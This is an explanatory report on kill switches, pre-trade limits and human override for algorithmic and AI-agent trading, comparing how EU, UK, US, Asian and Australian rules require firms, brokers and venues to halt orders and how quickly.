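# Kill switches and human override for autonomous trading: feasibility, timing and effects on where trading takes place

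## How automated trading works and what a kill switch stops

In automated trading, software chooses and sends orders for shares, futures, currencies and other instruments without a person approving each one. Professional trading without any algorithm is now the exception, according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance for national supervisors from the European Union's markets authority. The software reacts faster than any trader and can work in many markets at once, and its errors spread just as fast. In August 2012, for example, a software fault cost the US market maker Knight Capital hundreds of millions of dollars.

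A kill switch, called "kill functionality" in EU law, stops a trading system by cancelling its open orders and blocking new ones. Regulators require many firms that trade by algorithm to have one. AI has widened the discussion, and in 2026, for example, the Bank of England showed interest in halts that would cover a whole market. Such requirements raise the questions of whether a person can actually stop an automated system, how quickly they can do so, and whether requiring this ability pushes trading to other venues. A venue is any place where orders meet, such as an exchange, a crypto platform or a dark pool, which is a private venue that does not display its orders.

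### From decision to position

Suppose a fund wants to buy 50,000 shares. Its algorithm divides this "parent" order into 500 "child" orders of 100 shares each, and chooses a time, price and venue for each. How long this first stage takes depends on how much the algorithm has to compute. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) gives timings for the fastest cases, on the system behind the Eurex derivatives exchange and the Xetra share market. In the most active products, around ten firms respond to market data with an order in less than 2,830 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The exchange's own equipment takes up 2,787 of those nanoseconds, leaving the firm about 40.

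The child order then reaches the firm's gateway, the last point before it leaves the firm. Here pre-trade controls check its price and size, and whether it would take the firm over its limits. An algorithm caught in a loop can send a long series of orders that are acceptable individually but far too large together, so ESMA expects firms to compare the running total with the parent order as well.

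If the firm trades through a broker, the broker also checks orders against its own limits. Lime's *Latency in Trading*, a US broker's description of its service, reports that this check takes less than 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). The exchange may then check the order again. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), guidance from the futures industry's trade association, recommends a maximum order size at the trader, the broker and the exchange, because each has a different risk to contain.

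An order takes about 2 microseconds to reach Deutsche Börse from a server in the exchange's own data centre, and at least 50 or so from other networks. It then takes a median of 12 microseconds to get from the exchange's network card to the matching engine, the program that keeps the order book. For a firm with servers in the data centre, the whole trip from gateway to matching engine therefore takes roughly 15 to 25 microseconds. The engine gives the order its place in the queue and looks for a match. If a seller's price is acceptable, the order executes and the fund has a position, meaning what it owns or owes after its trades. If not, the order stays in the book as an open order and can execute at any later moment until someone cancels it.

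The exchange reports each execution on its public data feed and in a private confirmation to the firm, and the public report usually arrives first. In Eurex futures, it arrives a median of 7.5 microseconds earlier. A firm's record of its orders and positions is therefore always slightly out of date. Firms correct for this by comparing their records with a "drop copy", a separate near-real-time report from the exchange.

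A cancellation takes the same route through the exchange's systems as the order it is meant to remove, so a burst of activity can delay it. Deutsche Börse gives typical rates of 8,000 messages per millisecond at the gateway's network card and about 300 where matching starts. The rest wait in a queue, and an order can execute while its cancellation is still waiting. The exchange also limits each trading session to between 50 and 250 transactions per second. If every cancellation counted towards that limit, a firm that withdrew 500 orders one by one through a single session with the highest limit would need two seconds, which is a very long time in automated trading. FIA recommends that such limits never reject a cancellation, and a firm can also avoid the problem by cancelling all its orders with a single instruction.

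### Four actions with one name

People use "kill switch" for at least four different actions. Suppose a firm owns 10,000 shares at $50 each and has 500 open orders of 100 shares each, half to buy and half to sell, when its algorithm starts to malfunction.

| Action | The 500 open orders | New orders | The 10,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel open orders | Gone, except any that executed first | Still accepted | Still held |
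| Block new orders | Still live | Rejected | Still held, and open orders can change the total |
| Flatten the position | Still live unless cancelled separately | Sell orders must get through | Sold, if there are buyers |
| Pause the whole market | Usually still in the book, but unable to execute | Depends on the type of pause | Still held, with no way to sell on that venue |

Cancelling existing orders does little if the algorithm is still running, because the algorithm can send 500 replacements almost at once. Blocking only new orders leaves the firm exposed to those already in the order book. If all the buy orders execute and none of the sell orders do, the firm ends up with 35,000 shares. If only the sell orders execute, it owes 15,000 shares that it does not have.

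For this reason most exchanges combine the two, though not in the same way. Coinbase's *Kill Switch* describes a switch for its derivatives exchange that cancels all open orders and rejects new ones. Cboe's *Kill Switch Control* describes one for its futures exchange that always rejects new orders but cancels existing ones only if the user selects that option. CME Group's *Kill Switch* describes one that does both, blocking new orders in less than a second, though the cancellations may take longer. CME's switch does not cancel resting orders when a market is closed or in the last 30 seconds before it opens. It also does not cancel "mass quotes", the bundles of buying and selling prices that market makers send, so a market maker could activate the switch and still have live prices in the market.

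A firm cannot rely on turning off its own computer to cancel its orders. Many exchanges can cancel a session's orders when its connection drops, but FIA recommends making this service optional, since suddenly losing all its orders can add to a firm's risk. If a firm has not chosen the service, all 500 orders may stay live after it disconnects.

Even a complete cancel-and-block leaves the firm holding the 10,000 shares. If the price then falls by 2%, the firm loses $10,000 even though the switch worked. The switch may also have made the shares harder to sell, because a customer that CME Group has blocked can send only the messages that keep its connection alive. Some switches avoid this by allowing orders that reduce risk and blocking those that increase it.

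Flattening means trading until the position is back to zero, which is what some traders mean by "kill". *Automated Trading Emergency Protocols*, a guide on the retail trading forum NexusFi, uses "pause" for cancelling orders and blocking new ones, and "kill" for closing every position immediately. Selling a position is harder than cancelling an order because it requires a buyer and an open market, not just the venue's cooperation. The guide opens with an imagined case in which a kill switch is triggered during a central bank announcement and the exchange rejects the order to close the position.

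The fourth action, a circuit breaker, is a venue's automatic pause after a large price move, and it applies to everyone. FIA distinguishes pauses of a few seconds, which follow very sudden moves, from pauses of a few minutes. During some pauses, traders can still enter and cancel orders while the exchange matches none, so our firm could withdraw its 500 orders. During others, the exchange accepts no orders. In both cases, the faulty algorithm keeps running and can keep trading at any venue that is still open.

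FIA and ESMA differ somewhat on how much a firm should rely on the kill switch. FIA regards it as a last resort, and as possibly redundant where the trader, the broker and the exchange all have adequate pre-trade controls. That is persuasive for a single absurdly large order, which a size limit will catch, but less so for an algorithm that repeatedly sends ordinary-looking orders. Limits on positions and on repeated executions should catch those too, but only if someone has set them correctly for that strategy. ESMA takes a more graduated view, in which an alert from real-time monitoring may lead a firm to cancel orders, withdraw from a market or use the kill switch.

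### Override is not approval

Human override is a person's power to stop or change what an automated system is doing. Human approval, also called a "human in the loop", is a requirement that a person agree to an order before it goes out. Discussions of AI and trading often treat the two as the same, although they place quite different demands on a firm.

Approving each of the fund's 500 child orders would take about 42 minutes at five seconds per decision, and by then many of the prices would be out of date. Override requires no decision until something goes wrong, and then perhaps only one, but some harm will usually have occurred before anyone acts. Approval can prevent the first bad order, provided that the person is reading the orders and not just clicking. A firm that trades in microseconds can therefore comply with a rule that requires override, but it would have to stop trading at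 that speed to comply with one that requires approval.

Approval does not take a system outside the EU's rules on algorithmic trading either. ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if an algorithm has set the price, quantity or timing of an order, even if a trader authorises the order before submission.

Someone other than the trader can hold the power to override. CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch* describes a switch that works at three levels: a single trading session, an executing firm, or a clearing firm (which guarantees the trades) together with everyone who trades through it. Risk administrators at the executing and clearing firms can use it. FIA adds that a trader should not be able to undo a switch that its broker has activated, and at Cboe, resetting a switch during a trading segment requires a call to the exchange's trade desk. The technology also raises a concern about independence.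 After Knight's failure, Michael Chin, who ran the risk-software company Mantara, argued that monitoring must sit outside the trading system because a cascading failure could otherwise disable both. *Taming Runaway Algos in the Wake of Knight* (Flanagan, 2012) makes clear that Chin had such a product to sell, but his engineering point is sound.

Human override, as defined above, is the power to hold orders back. Supervisors also write of traders "overriding" a soft block, which means confirming an order that a warning has stopped, so that the order goes out.

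### Fixed rules and AI trading agents

A fixed-rule algorithm follows instructions that someone wrote in advance. An AI trading agent starts from a goal and uses a learned model, often a language model, to plan and carry out several steps by itself. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the US retail broker, includes sample requests that illustrate both. One tells the agent to buy $100 of a certain share whenever the price falls by 2% or more in a day, so anyone who reads the rule can tell what the next order will be. Another asks the agent to search news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, which means nobody, including the customer, can list the orders beforehand.

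Greg Ruppert of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, makes a similar distinction. He writes in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents can plan, decide and act towards a goal without predefined rules, and he lists action without human validation and approval among their risks.

*AI in Trading* (2026), a review by FMSB, a standards body for wholesale markets, describes a range of uses for AI in professional markets. At one end, a model forecasts prices or volumes and a conventional algorithm does the trading. Further along, AI chooses the venue for an order or adjusts a market maker's prices. At the far end, an agent would invest, trade and monitor its own results, but in February 2026 FMSB found no fully autonomous AI in wholesale trading. Language models are too slow to work close to the market, so in the review's example of a currency dealer they only turn news and analysts'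 reports into signals for other models. The gateway, which is separate from the AI, applies limits on price, size and position to every order, regardless of what produced it.

Retail trading moved faster. In May 2026 Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reported that customers would soon be able to let AI agents trade shares from a separate account, which limits the agent to the money in it. The product offers both approval and override. Customers review each trade by default, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, but an agent with permission to act alone can trade without confirmation. Robinhood (2026) also promised in its launch announcement that customers could disable their agents instantly, but the broker cautions in its risk warning that AI-driven strategies may "be difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

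Errors are harder to notice when an agent is trading than when a program follows a fixed rule. A person can check each order against a fixed rule, but an agent's odd purchase may be an error or the result of research that the customer has not read. Disabling the agent blocks new orders, but the shares it has already bought stay in the account, and its open orders may stay in the market unless the customer or the broker cancels them.

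## What regulators require today and how quickly a halt must happen

Most rules on halting automated trading predate AI agents, and they apply regardless of the kind of software that generated the order. The European Union and the UK require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. US rules rely more on checks before an order reaches the market, and the US derivatives regulator withdrew a proposal that would have required a kill switch at many trading firms. Several regulators say that a firm must be able to stop trading "immediately", but none of the rules discussed below sets a time limit in seconds for a person to do so.

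### The duty to cancel orders in the EU and UK

The central EU provision is Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). The regulation is known as RTS 6 because it is one of the "regulatory technical standards" that fill in details of MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets. In an emergency, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel "immediately" some or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue to which it connects, including orders from its traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. It needs this information to cancel one faulty algorithm's orders and leave the others in place.

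Article 12 is narrower than the usual meaning of "kill switch" because it covers cancelling existing orders but does not mention new ones. Other articles of the European Commission's regulation cover stopping the algorithm itself. Article 5 requires firms to develop and test their algorithms so that someone can switch them off in stressed markets. Article 14 requires a firm's business continuity plan to include arrangements for shutting down an algorithm or a whole trading system, a policy on using the kill functionality, and alternative ways to manage outstanding orders and positions. No article requires the firm to close its positions after a halt.

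Article 14 also requires that a shutdown not create disorderly trading conditions. This can be hard to reconcile with the duty to act "immediately", particularly for a market maker whose orders make up much of the book in a thinly traded share. The regulation sets no priority between the two duties.

Under ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), issued before the rules took effect in January 2018, a firm with several trading systems may give each its own switch and may combine switches with written procedures. It does not need a single button for all its orders, in all asset classes, for itself and its clients. However, a single decision must be able to trigger the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset of them. If a firm has one unified system, ESMA suggests that it could put a button at the highest level, with gradual procedures to limit the risk of disorder.

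A firm that trades shares, futures and bonds on three separate systems could comply by having three switches and a procedure for relaying one manager's instruction to all three operators. It would probably not comply if each desk had to discuss separately whether to stop. A procedure that depends on telephone calls is harder to judge, because ESMA requires an immediate result but does not say how many seconds the calls may take.

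The UK kept this law when it left the EU's legal system. Article 12 has the same wording in *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), part of the Financial Conduct Authority's rulebook. An October 2025 amendment adapted the annual self-assessment to UK law but did not change the rules on kill functionality. A firm active in both London and Paris can therefore design one switch for both, although the two authorities may come to interpret the wording differently.

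### What the five-second limit covers

RTS 6 sets a time limit in seconds for the alert but not for the halt. Article 16 of the European Commission's text requires firms to monitor their algorithmic trading in real time and to have systems that generate an alert "within five seconds after the relevant event". The firm must then take remedial action "as soon as possible", which may include an orderly withdrawal from the market. A recital, part of the explanatory preamble, adds that this should take account of "a reasonable level of efficiency and expenditure" for the people and systems concerned. Recitals do not create duties, but this one gives a firm some basis to argue that a faster response would have cost too much.

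A faulty algorithm can do serious damage in five seconds. At 250 transactions per second, the highest session limit that Deutsche Börse gives, it could send 1,250 orders before a compliant alert appeared. If each order were for 100 shares at $50, the total would be $6.25 million. This example assumes that the firm's other controls have failed and it depends on the alert alone. A well-set limit on messages or positions should take effect much earlier.

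It is also unclear when the five seconds begin. The starting event is obvious for a single order at an absurd price. But when an algorithm is stuck in a loop, each order may look normal on its own, and the starting event might be the first repeated order, the hundredth, or the moment the total passes some threshold. The regulation leaves this to the firm, which can in effect delay the start of the five seconds by choosing a less sensitive alert. The article names only one trigger precisely, which is when an algorithm or a client's order sets off a venue's circuit breaker.

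Who sees the alert may matter as much as when it appears. The trader in charge of the algorithm must monitor it, and so must a risk function that does not report to that trader and can challenge them. Compliance staff must have direct access to the kill functionality or be in contact at all times with someone who does. The European Commission also requires firms to test their communication channels, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. Under these rules, the person who notices a problem need not be the one with the power to stop it. That separation guards against a hasty or mistaken halt, but every extra conversation gives orders more time to execute.

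Article 15 requires "repeated automated execution throttles", which disable a trading system without human intervention once a strategy has run a set number of times. The system stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. At 250 orders per second, a limit of 50 repetitions would trigger the throttle after a fifth of a second. Staff then decide whether to restart trading, which is much easier under pressure than deciding whether to stop it. However, the protection depends on the limit, which each firm chooses because the regulation does not set one.

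Surveillance for market manipulation can be slower. A firm's system must be able to produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process is partly manual. An algorithm that manipulates prices without breaching any limit or looking disorderly might therefore run for a whole session before the firm was required to detect it.

### Clients, suppliers and exemptions

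Some brokers let clients send orders to an exchange under the broker's own trading code, an arrangement called direct electronic access. The European Commission requires the broker to apply its own monitoring and pre-trade controls to these orders, separately from anything the client does, and only the broker may set the limits. The broker must be able to stop a client's orders and to suspend the service. If the client passes its access on to clients of its own, the broker must still be able to tell their order flows apart, which lets it stop one without stopping the rest. It need not know who is behind each flow.

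A broker that gives clients market access still has regulatory responsibility for their algorithmic trading. In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA explains that an authorised investment firm trading through a broker must comply with RTS 6 itself, and the broker must ensure that it does. If the client is not an investment firm under MiFID II, the broker alone is responsible. ESMA also regards a firm as engaged in algorithmic trading when it executes an order generated by another firm's algorithm. The briefing does not discuss retail customers' AI agents, but its reasoning would make it difficult for a European broker to treat a customer's runaway agent as solely the customer's responsibility.

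Reliance on suppliers is a more pressing issue for AI, since many firms will rent a model instead of building one. ESMA lets a firm rely on a contract for some technical requirements that it cannot meet itself, for example because the provider runs the system. But ESMA says the firm should have the "unconditional capacity to monitor, suspend, or terminate algorithmic trading" without needing the provider's consent or help. A contract that required the firm to ask the provider to disconnect a trading model would not meet this requirement, even if the provider promised to answer within a minute. A firm can avoid the problem by placing its own switch between the model and the market. If a company outside the EU supplies the algorithm without being authorised in the EU, the European firm bears the whole responsibility.

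RTS 6 does not apply to a firm that neither trades by algorithm nor provides direct electronic access, although ESMA still expects such a firm to have controls against erroneous orders. RTS 6 also does not cover software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity, provided that no algorithm executes the trade. Routers that only choose the venue are outside its scope too, but "smart" routers that also change an order's size or timing are covered.

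The exemption for human involvement applies only if a person determines every trading parameter, so a trader's approval is not enough. A firm is not trading algorithmically if an AI agent recommends a share and a trader decides how much to buy, when and at what price, but it is if the agent fills in the order and the trader clicks "approve". ESMA also includes machine-learning models that influence an algorithm's decisions without executing trades. This could well apply to the language models that some currency dealers use to turn news into signals for other models.

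The briefing guides national supervisors and does not bind firms. It followed a joint review in 2024, which responded to a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Supervisors found that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that firms' practices differed and were "not always robust".

### What venues must be able to do

RTS 6 places the first duty on the trading firm, which may be least able to act if its own systems have failed. A companion regulation, RTS 7 (Delegated Regulation 2017/584), therefore requires trading venues to operate a kill functionality as well. A venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member cannot delete them for technical reasons and asks the venue to do so, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or a regulator has suspended the member.

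The venue must also be able to suspend access, on its own initiative or at the request of the member, its clearing firm or the regulator. Together, these powers come closer to the full cancel-and-block switch than Article 12 does. They also provide a second way to cancel orders left in the market when a firm loses its connection. But each venue can cancel only the orders in its own book, so a firm that trades on ten venues may need to contact ten operators. RTS 7 does not specify how many seconds a venue has to carry out a request.

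### Why the AI Act's stop button does not apply

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes some financial ones, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not trading, so this requirement does not extend to AI traders.

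ESMA confirms in its briefing that AI-based algorithmic trading is currently outside the high-risk category. It adds that the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year, so trading could be included later. It also says that a trading system that interacts directly with people may have to meet the Act's transparency requirements, which concern whether users know they are dealing with an AI. Those requirements would matter for a chat-based trading assistant but would not give anyone a way to stop it.

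RTS 6 currently requires AI trading systems in the EU to have a kill switch. The AI Act would not replace that rule even if trading were classified as high-risk, because a stop button on a model only ends its computation, while the kill switch required by Article 12 of RTS 6 withdraws orders the model has already sent.

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, so ESMA applies existing duties to it. ESMA says supervisors should look at how firms' annual self-assessments deal with AI. Because compliance staff must have a general understanding of how their firm's algorithms work, ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable. That is a demanding standard for a trading agent built on a large language model, and ESMA does not specify in its briefing how detailed an explanation must be.

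ESMA is also concerned that many small recalibrations could add up to a material, untested change in a model. It recommends that firms consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component or change the logic of a kill switch. The thresholds that trigger a halt reflect how the model traded before retraining. A new version that trades twice as often might trigger a halt on a normal day, while one that trades in smaller amounts might never reach the thresholds.

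### The United States: limits before orders

Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, is the main US safeguard against runaway orders in shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted it in November 2010, largely to end "naked" access, in which customers sent orders to an exchange in a broker's name, bypassing the broker's checks. A broker with market access must have controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, or that appear erroneous because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, with limited exceptions, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

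The rule sets a stopping point in money. It does not require a kill switch by name or specify how fast a person must act. If a broker has a threshold of $2 million and a faulty algorithm sends orders worth $5,000 each, the system should reject every order after the 400th. At 250 orders per second, the algorithm reaches that point in 1.6 seconds, and the system should stop it whether or not anyone is watching. For this kind of fault, such a threshold protects better than a switch that depends on a person.

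A trading limit works only if the firm has connected it to its orders. The SEC brought its first case under its market access rule against Knight Capital, which paid $12 million in 2013. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted positions built up, but had not linked it to automated controls that could stop the trading.

The United States came close to adopting a rule like Europe's for derivatives. In November 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). It would have required firms within its scope to be able to disengage their algorithms immediately, cancel some or all of their resting orders, and prevent new ones. As written, the proposal was more complete than Article 12 of RTS 6 because it put all three abilities in one provision.

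Most of the opposition to the proposal concerned provisions other than the kill switch. One would have required firms to keep their source code available for inspection by the authorities without a subpoena, and trading firms objected strongly because the code contains their strategies. Another would have required some firms that traded only for themselves to register. A revised version in 2016 covered fewer firms and added some protection for source code, but the dispute continued. In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the whole proposal, including the provision on order cancellation.

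In December 2020, the CFTC replaced its proposed Regulation AT with three Electronic Trading Risk Principles, which bind exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate market disruptions and system anomalies linked to electronic trading. It must also subject all electronic orders to its own pre-trade risk controls and promptly notify the CFTC of significant disruptions. The principles do not prescribe a kill switch, although large exchanges such as CME Group provide one. Exchanges can update their controls without waiting for a new regulation, but a trading firm's duty to be able to halt its trading depends on each exchange's rules, and a firm active on several exchanges may face different requirements.

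### US proposals on AI agents in 2026

The CFTC is considering the subject again because of AI agents. Its chairman, Michael Selig, has indicated that the agency may write new rules for AI in higher-risk uses such as trading and financial advice, according to WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. The agency was already meeting firms that wanted to build AI models into trading-advice software and exchange functions. Selig expected many tools for developing trading strategies through a chat interface, and said he did not want to stifle innovation.

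In September, the CFTC (2026) announced a series of public roundtables on financial technology. The first, on October 28, was to cover AI and "agentic finance", the use of AI agents in financial transactions. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) reported that one of its two sessions would examine whether and how the existing framework should apply when agents trade on someone's behalf. Because the CFTC is still asking whether its rules cover agents, it is unlikely to decide soon how quickly a person must be able to stop one.

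Selig promised a "grounded" approach to agentic finance that would take account of its risks, and asked the industry how the agency should respond, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. The CFTC proposed a rule on December 3, after the forum, but Newsroom America's *CFTC Seeks Public Comment on Rule Amendments to Strengthen Retail Trader Protections* (2026) describes it as a response to the growth in retail participation in derivatives markets. Better protection for retail customers could affect those who use agents, but it falls well short of a duty to stop an agent.

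The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill from July 2026, would bind the developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and not the firms that use those models to trade, such as a fund that rents a model and connects it to its broker. This distinction makes practical sense because a developer can shut down a model but usually has no access to the fund's exchange account, so it could not cancel the fund's open orders.

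### Rules in Asia and Australia

Hong Kong has one of the clearest requirements. Its Securities and Futures Commission's code of conduct has applied detailed standards to electronic trading since January 2014. A licensed firm must be able to immediately prevent its system from generating and sending orders, and to cancel unexecuted orders already in the market. The code combines these two actions, which RTS 6 covers in separate articles.

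The Australian Securities and Investments Commission's 2017 market integrity rules for securities require participants that use automated order processing to have controls over the order-sending system. These controls must let them suspend, limit or prohibit automated processing immediately, either entirely or for particular clients or products.

In February 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India issued a circular that extends kill switches to retail customers who trade by algorithm through their brokers. Each algorithmic order carries an identifier, and exchanges must be able to use a kill switch on the orders from a particular algorithm. Customers who write their own algorithms need to register them only above a certain rate of orders per second. Of the rules discussed here, this comes closest to fitting a market in which many retail customers have their own AI agents, because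 the exchange can stop one algorithm without stopping the broker's other customers from trading. It would be less useful if thousands of customers used the same model under different identifiers, since the exchange would first have to recognise that they shared a model.

The China Securities Regulatory Commission's provisions on programme trading, in force since October 2024, require investors to act immediately, with measures such as suspending trading and withdrawing orders, if a sudden event could seriously disturb the market. Such events include major technical failures and major human errors. The investor must also report the matter to its broker and the exchange. RTS 6, by contrast, mostly sets out the capabilities firms must have and leaves more of the decision about using the switch to them.

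### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must be able to stop trading | What they must be able to stop | Time limit | Who is outside the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK, RTS 6 | The trading firm; also a broker that provides direct access | Any or all unexecuted orders; other articles cover shutting down the algorithm | "Immediately"; five seconds for alerts only | Firms that neither trade by algorithm nor provide direct access |
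| EU, RTS 7 | The trading venue | A member's orders and its access | No number of seconds | Trading firms, which RTS 6 covers |
| US, Rule 15c3-5 | The broker with market access | New orders that breach credit, capital, price or size limits | Automatic, before the order enters the market | Traders who are not brokers, though their broker's controls apply to them |
| US, Electronic Trading Risk Principles | The futures exchange | Disruptions and anomalies, by means that the exchange chooses | No number of seconds | Trading firms, except through the exchange's rules |
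| Hong Kong, code of conduct | The licensed firm | New orders and unexecuted orders | "Immediately" for new orders | Trading in products that are not on an exchange |
| Australia, market integrity rules | The market participant | Automated order processing, in whole or in part | Immediate | Participants that do not use automated order processing |
| India, 2025 circular | The exchange | Orders from a particular algorithm | No number of seconds | Slower self-written algorithms, from registration only |
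| China, 2024 provisions | The investor | Its trading and its orders | Immediate, once a serious event occurs | Futures trading, which has separate rules |

### Why a number of seconds is hard to write

No rule in the table limits how many seconds a human halt may take, and neither did Regulation AT. The most useful measure for such a limit would be the halt time, which runs from the first harmful order until no further harmful order can execute. It includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do, activating the switch, and waiting for the venue to process the cancellations. RTS 6 sets a time limit only for noticing the problem, and the firm largely decides what counts as an event.

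The effect of a rule giving a person ten seconds to respond would depend on when the time started. If it started at the alert, a firm with poor monitoring could comply easily because its alerts would come late. A firm sending 250 orders per second could take the full five seconds allowed for its alert and another ten to respond, sending 3,750 orders without breaking either limit. If the time started at the first harmful order, the firm would have a strong reason to improve its monitoring. But investigators often identify that order only afterwards, and a firm could break the rule before anyone had a reasonable chance to notice the problem.

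A fixed time limit would let firms test themselves against it and let supervisors compare one firm with another, which is difficult when the standard is "immediately". That standard can adapt to technology, since a delay that seemed acceptable in 2017 may not seem so now. But it also leaves a firm unsure whether its procedure complies until a supervisor examines it, perhaps after an accident.

For the fastest systems, a rule that limits orders or money is probably better than one that limits how long a person may take to halt trading. The European throttle stops a strategy after a set number of repetitions, and the US capital threshold stops orders after a set amount of exposure. Both limit the damage directly and act as fast as the system they control. A time limit for people is more useful where such automatic limits are weakest, as when an agent makes a series of unwise trades that are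 each well within its permitted size. Most of the delay then comes from recognising the mistake, so a rule that timed only the use of the switch would miss it.

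## Building and testing a kill switch

A firm can stop its orders at five points on their way to the market: inside the trading strategy, at the firm's own gateway, at the broker, at the venue and at the clearing firm. A switch further from the strategy covers more orders and is less likely to fail along with the system it has to stop, but it tends to act later and to stop healthy trading too. No single location covers every fault, so most firms need switches at several points, along with automatic limits for errors that develop faster than a person can react.

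### Five places for a switch

| Location | Information available there | What it can stop | Who controls it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The purpose of each order, and the strategy's own record of its trades | One strategy | The trader | The fault disables the switch too |
| Firm's gateway | All orders that pass through it | One strategy, one trader or the whole firm | The firm's risk staff | Orders leave by another route |
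| Broker | Orders from every client that uses the broker | One client, or part of its trading | The broker | The client also uses other brokers |
| Venue | Every order and trade on that venue | A trading session, or all of a firm's trading there | The exchange, and firms to which it gives access | Orders on other venues stay live |
| Clearing firm | The trades and positions it guarantees | All trading that it guarantees | The clearing firm's risk staff | It acts late and stops healthy strategies |

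Only the strategy has access to the reason for an order. If a fund wants 50,000 shares and its algorithm has already bought them in 500 orders of 100, the strategy's code can identify order 501 as a mistake, but the exchange sees an ordinary order for 100 shares. However, a program stuck in a loop may never reach the code that checks whether someone has pressed "stop", and its record of what it has bought may be what is wrong. FIA therefore suggests that a firm's kill switch may be separate from the trading application, and that both the trader and the person responsible for risk can operate it.

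The gateway is usually the best place for the firm's main switch because it can combine orders from many strategies and does not depend on any of them. The UK FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found this arrangement at many of the firms it covered, where an order that breached a pre-trade control could not leave the internal gateway. The protection is incomplete if the firm has a second gateway or a trader with a separate terminal. In the United States, FINRA's *Market Access Rule* criticises firms that rely on several stand-alone control systems without considering them together. Such a firm might miss a customer who sends a modest number of messages through each of ten connections but an excessive number in total.

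A broker can stop a client whose own systems have failed, if it can tell that client's orders from everyone else's. The European Commission requires brokers that offer direct electronic access to give each client, trading desk and trader a unique code. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a help page from a trading-software supplier, describes a cancellation tool built for the EU rules. The user can select orders by account, trader, contract or algorithm, and must then confirm the request. Confirming takes a second or two but may stop the user from cancelling the wrong client's orders.

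The venue has the definitive record of which orders are live, but only in its own book. The equity kill switch that Nasdaq described in a 2020 guide uses a limit on the total value of a firm's trades, and the firm can choose to include its open orders in that total. When the total exceeds the limit, Nasdaq disables the firm's order-entry ports and cancels its open orders, except those it has routed to other exchanges. Nasdaq calculates the total separately for each of its three US share markets, so a firm with a $20 million limit on each could trade $60 million before all three stopped it.

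Nasdaq sends warning emails at 50, 75, 85, 90 and 95% of the limit. An algorithm that trades $5,000 of shares 250 times a second on one market would reach a $20 million limit in 16 seconds. The first email would give the firm eight seconds' warning and the last less than one. The limit is also a crude measure of risk because it adds purchases and sales together. A market maker that has bought $15 million of shares and sold $15 million has used $30 million of its limit, but may have no position. It would have to set a high limit to get through a normal day, which would make the switch slow to stop a real fault.

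A clearing firm guarantees its clients' trades, so it has a strong reason to stop a client that could fail to pay. The European Commission requires the firm to monitor clients' positions against its limits as close to real time as possible. At Cboe's futures exchange, a trading firm can select individual orders to cancel, while a clearing firm can act only on a whole firm identifier, according to Cboe's *Cancel Orders (Kill Switch)*. A clearing firm can also stop only the trading it guarantees. In an example from CME Group, a trading firm uses one clearing firm for the CME exchange and another for the Chicago Board of Trade, which CME Group also owns. If the first clearing firm activates the switch, the trading firm can keep trading on the Chicago Board of Trade.

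### Limits that act before a person can

An algorithm that sends 250 orders per second sends one every four milliseconds. Nobody can read an alert in that time, but a broker's automatic check on an order can take less than 10 microseconds. Pre-trade controls can therefore refuse the second bad order, and often the first, leaving the kill switch to deal with whatever they miss.

Article 15 of RTS 6 requires five such controls. The firm chooses the limits, so the figures below are only examples for a share that trades at $50.

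1. A price collar blocks orders too far from a reference price. A collar of 5% would reject an offer to buy at $60. The European Commission requires firms to check prices over a period as well as order by order, which can catch an algorithm that raises its price in many small steps.
2. A maximum order value, such as $100,000, blocks a single order for 10,000 shares, which would cost $500,000.
3. A maximum order volume, such as 10,000 shares, is more useful for cheap shares. At $2 a share, the value limit alone would allow an order for 50,000 shares, which could be far more than the market can absorb.
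4. A maximum message limit stops the firm from sending too many new orders, changes and cancellations.
5. A repeated automated execution throttle disables the system after a strategy has run a set number of times.

The message limit can get in the way of a halt because it also covers cancellations. FIA advises that a throttle should never reject a cancellation, and this applies to a firm's own limit as much as to the exchange's. A firm can avoid the problem by reserving part of its allowance for cancellations, or by using a single message that cancels everything. Exchanges do not always follow FIA's advice. According to *Messaging Controls*, CME Group counts quote cancellations towards its limit on market makers' quote messages, and rejects further messages once a session exceeds it. CME then tries to cancel all the session's resting quotes itself, which makes the rejection less dangerous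 but leaves the market maker dependent on the exchange.

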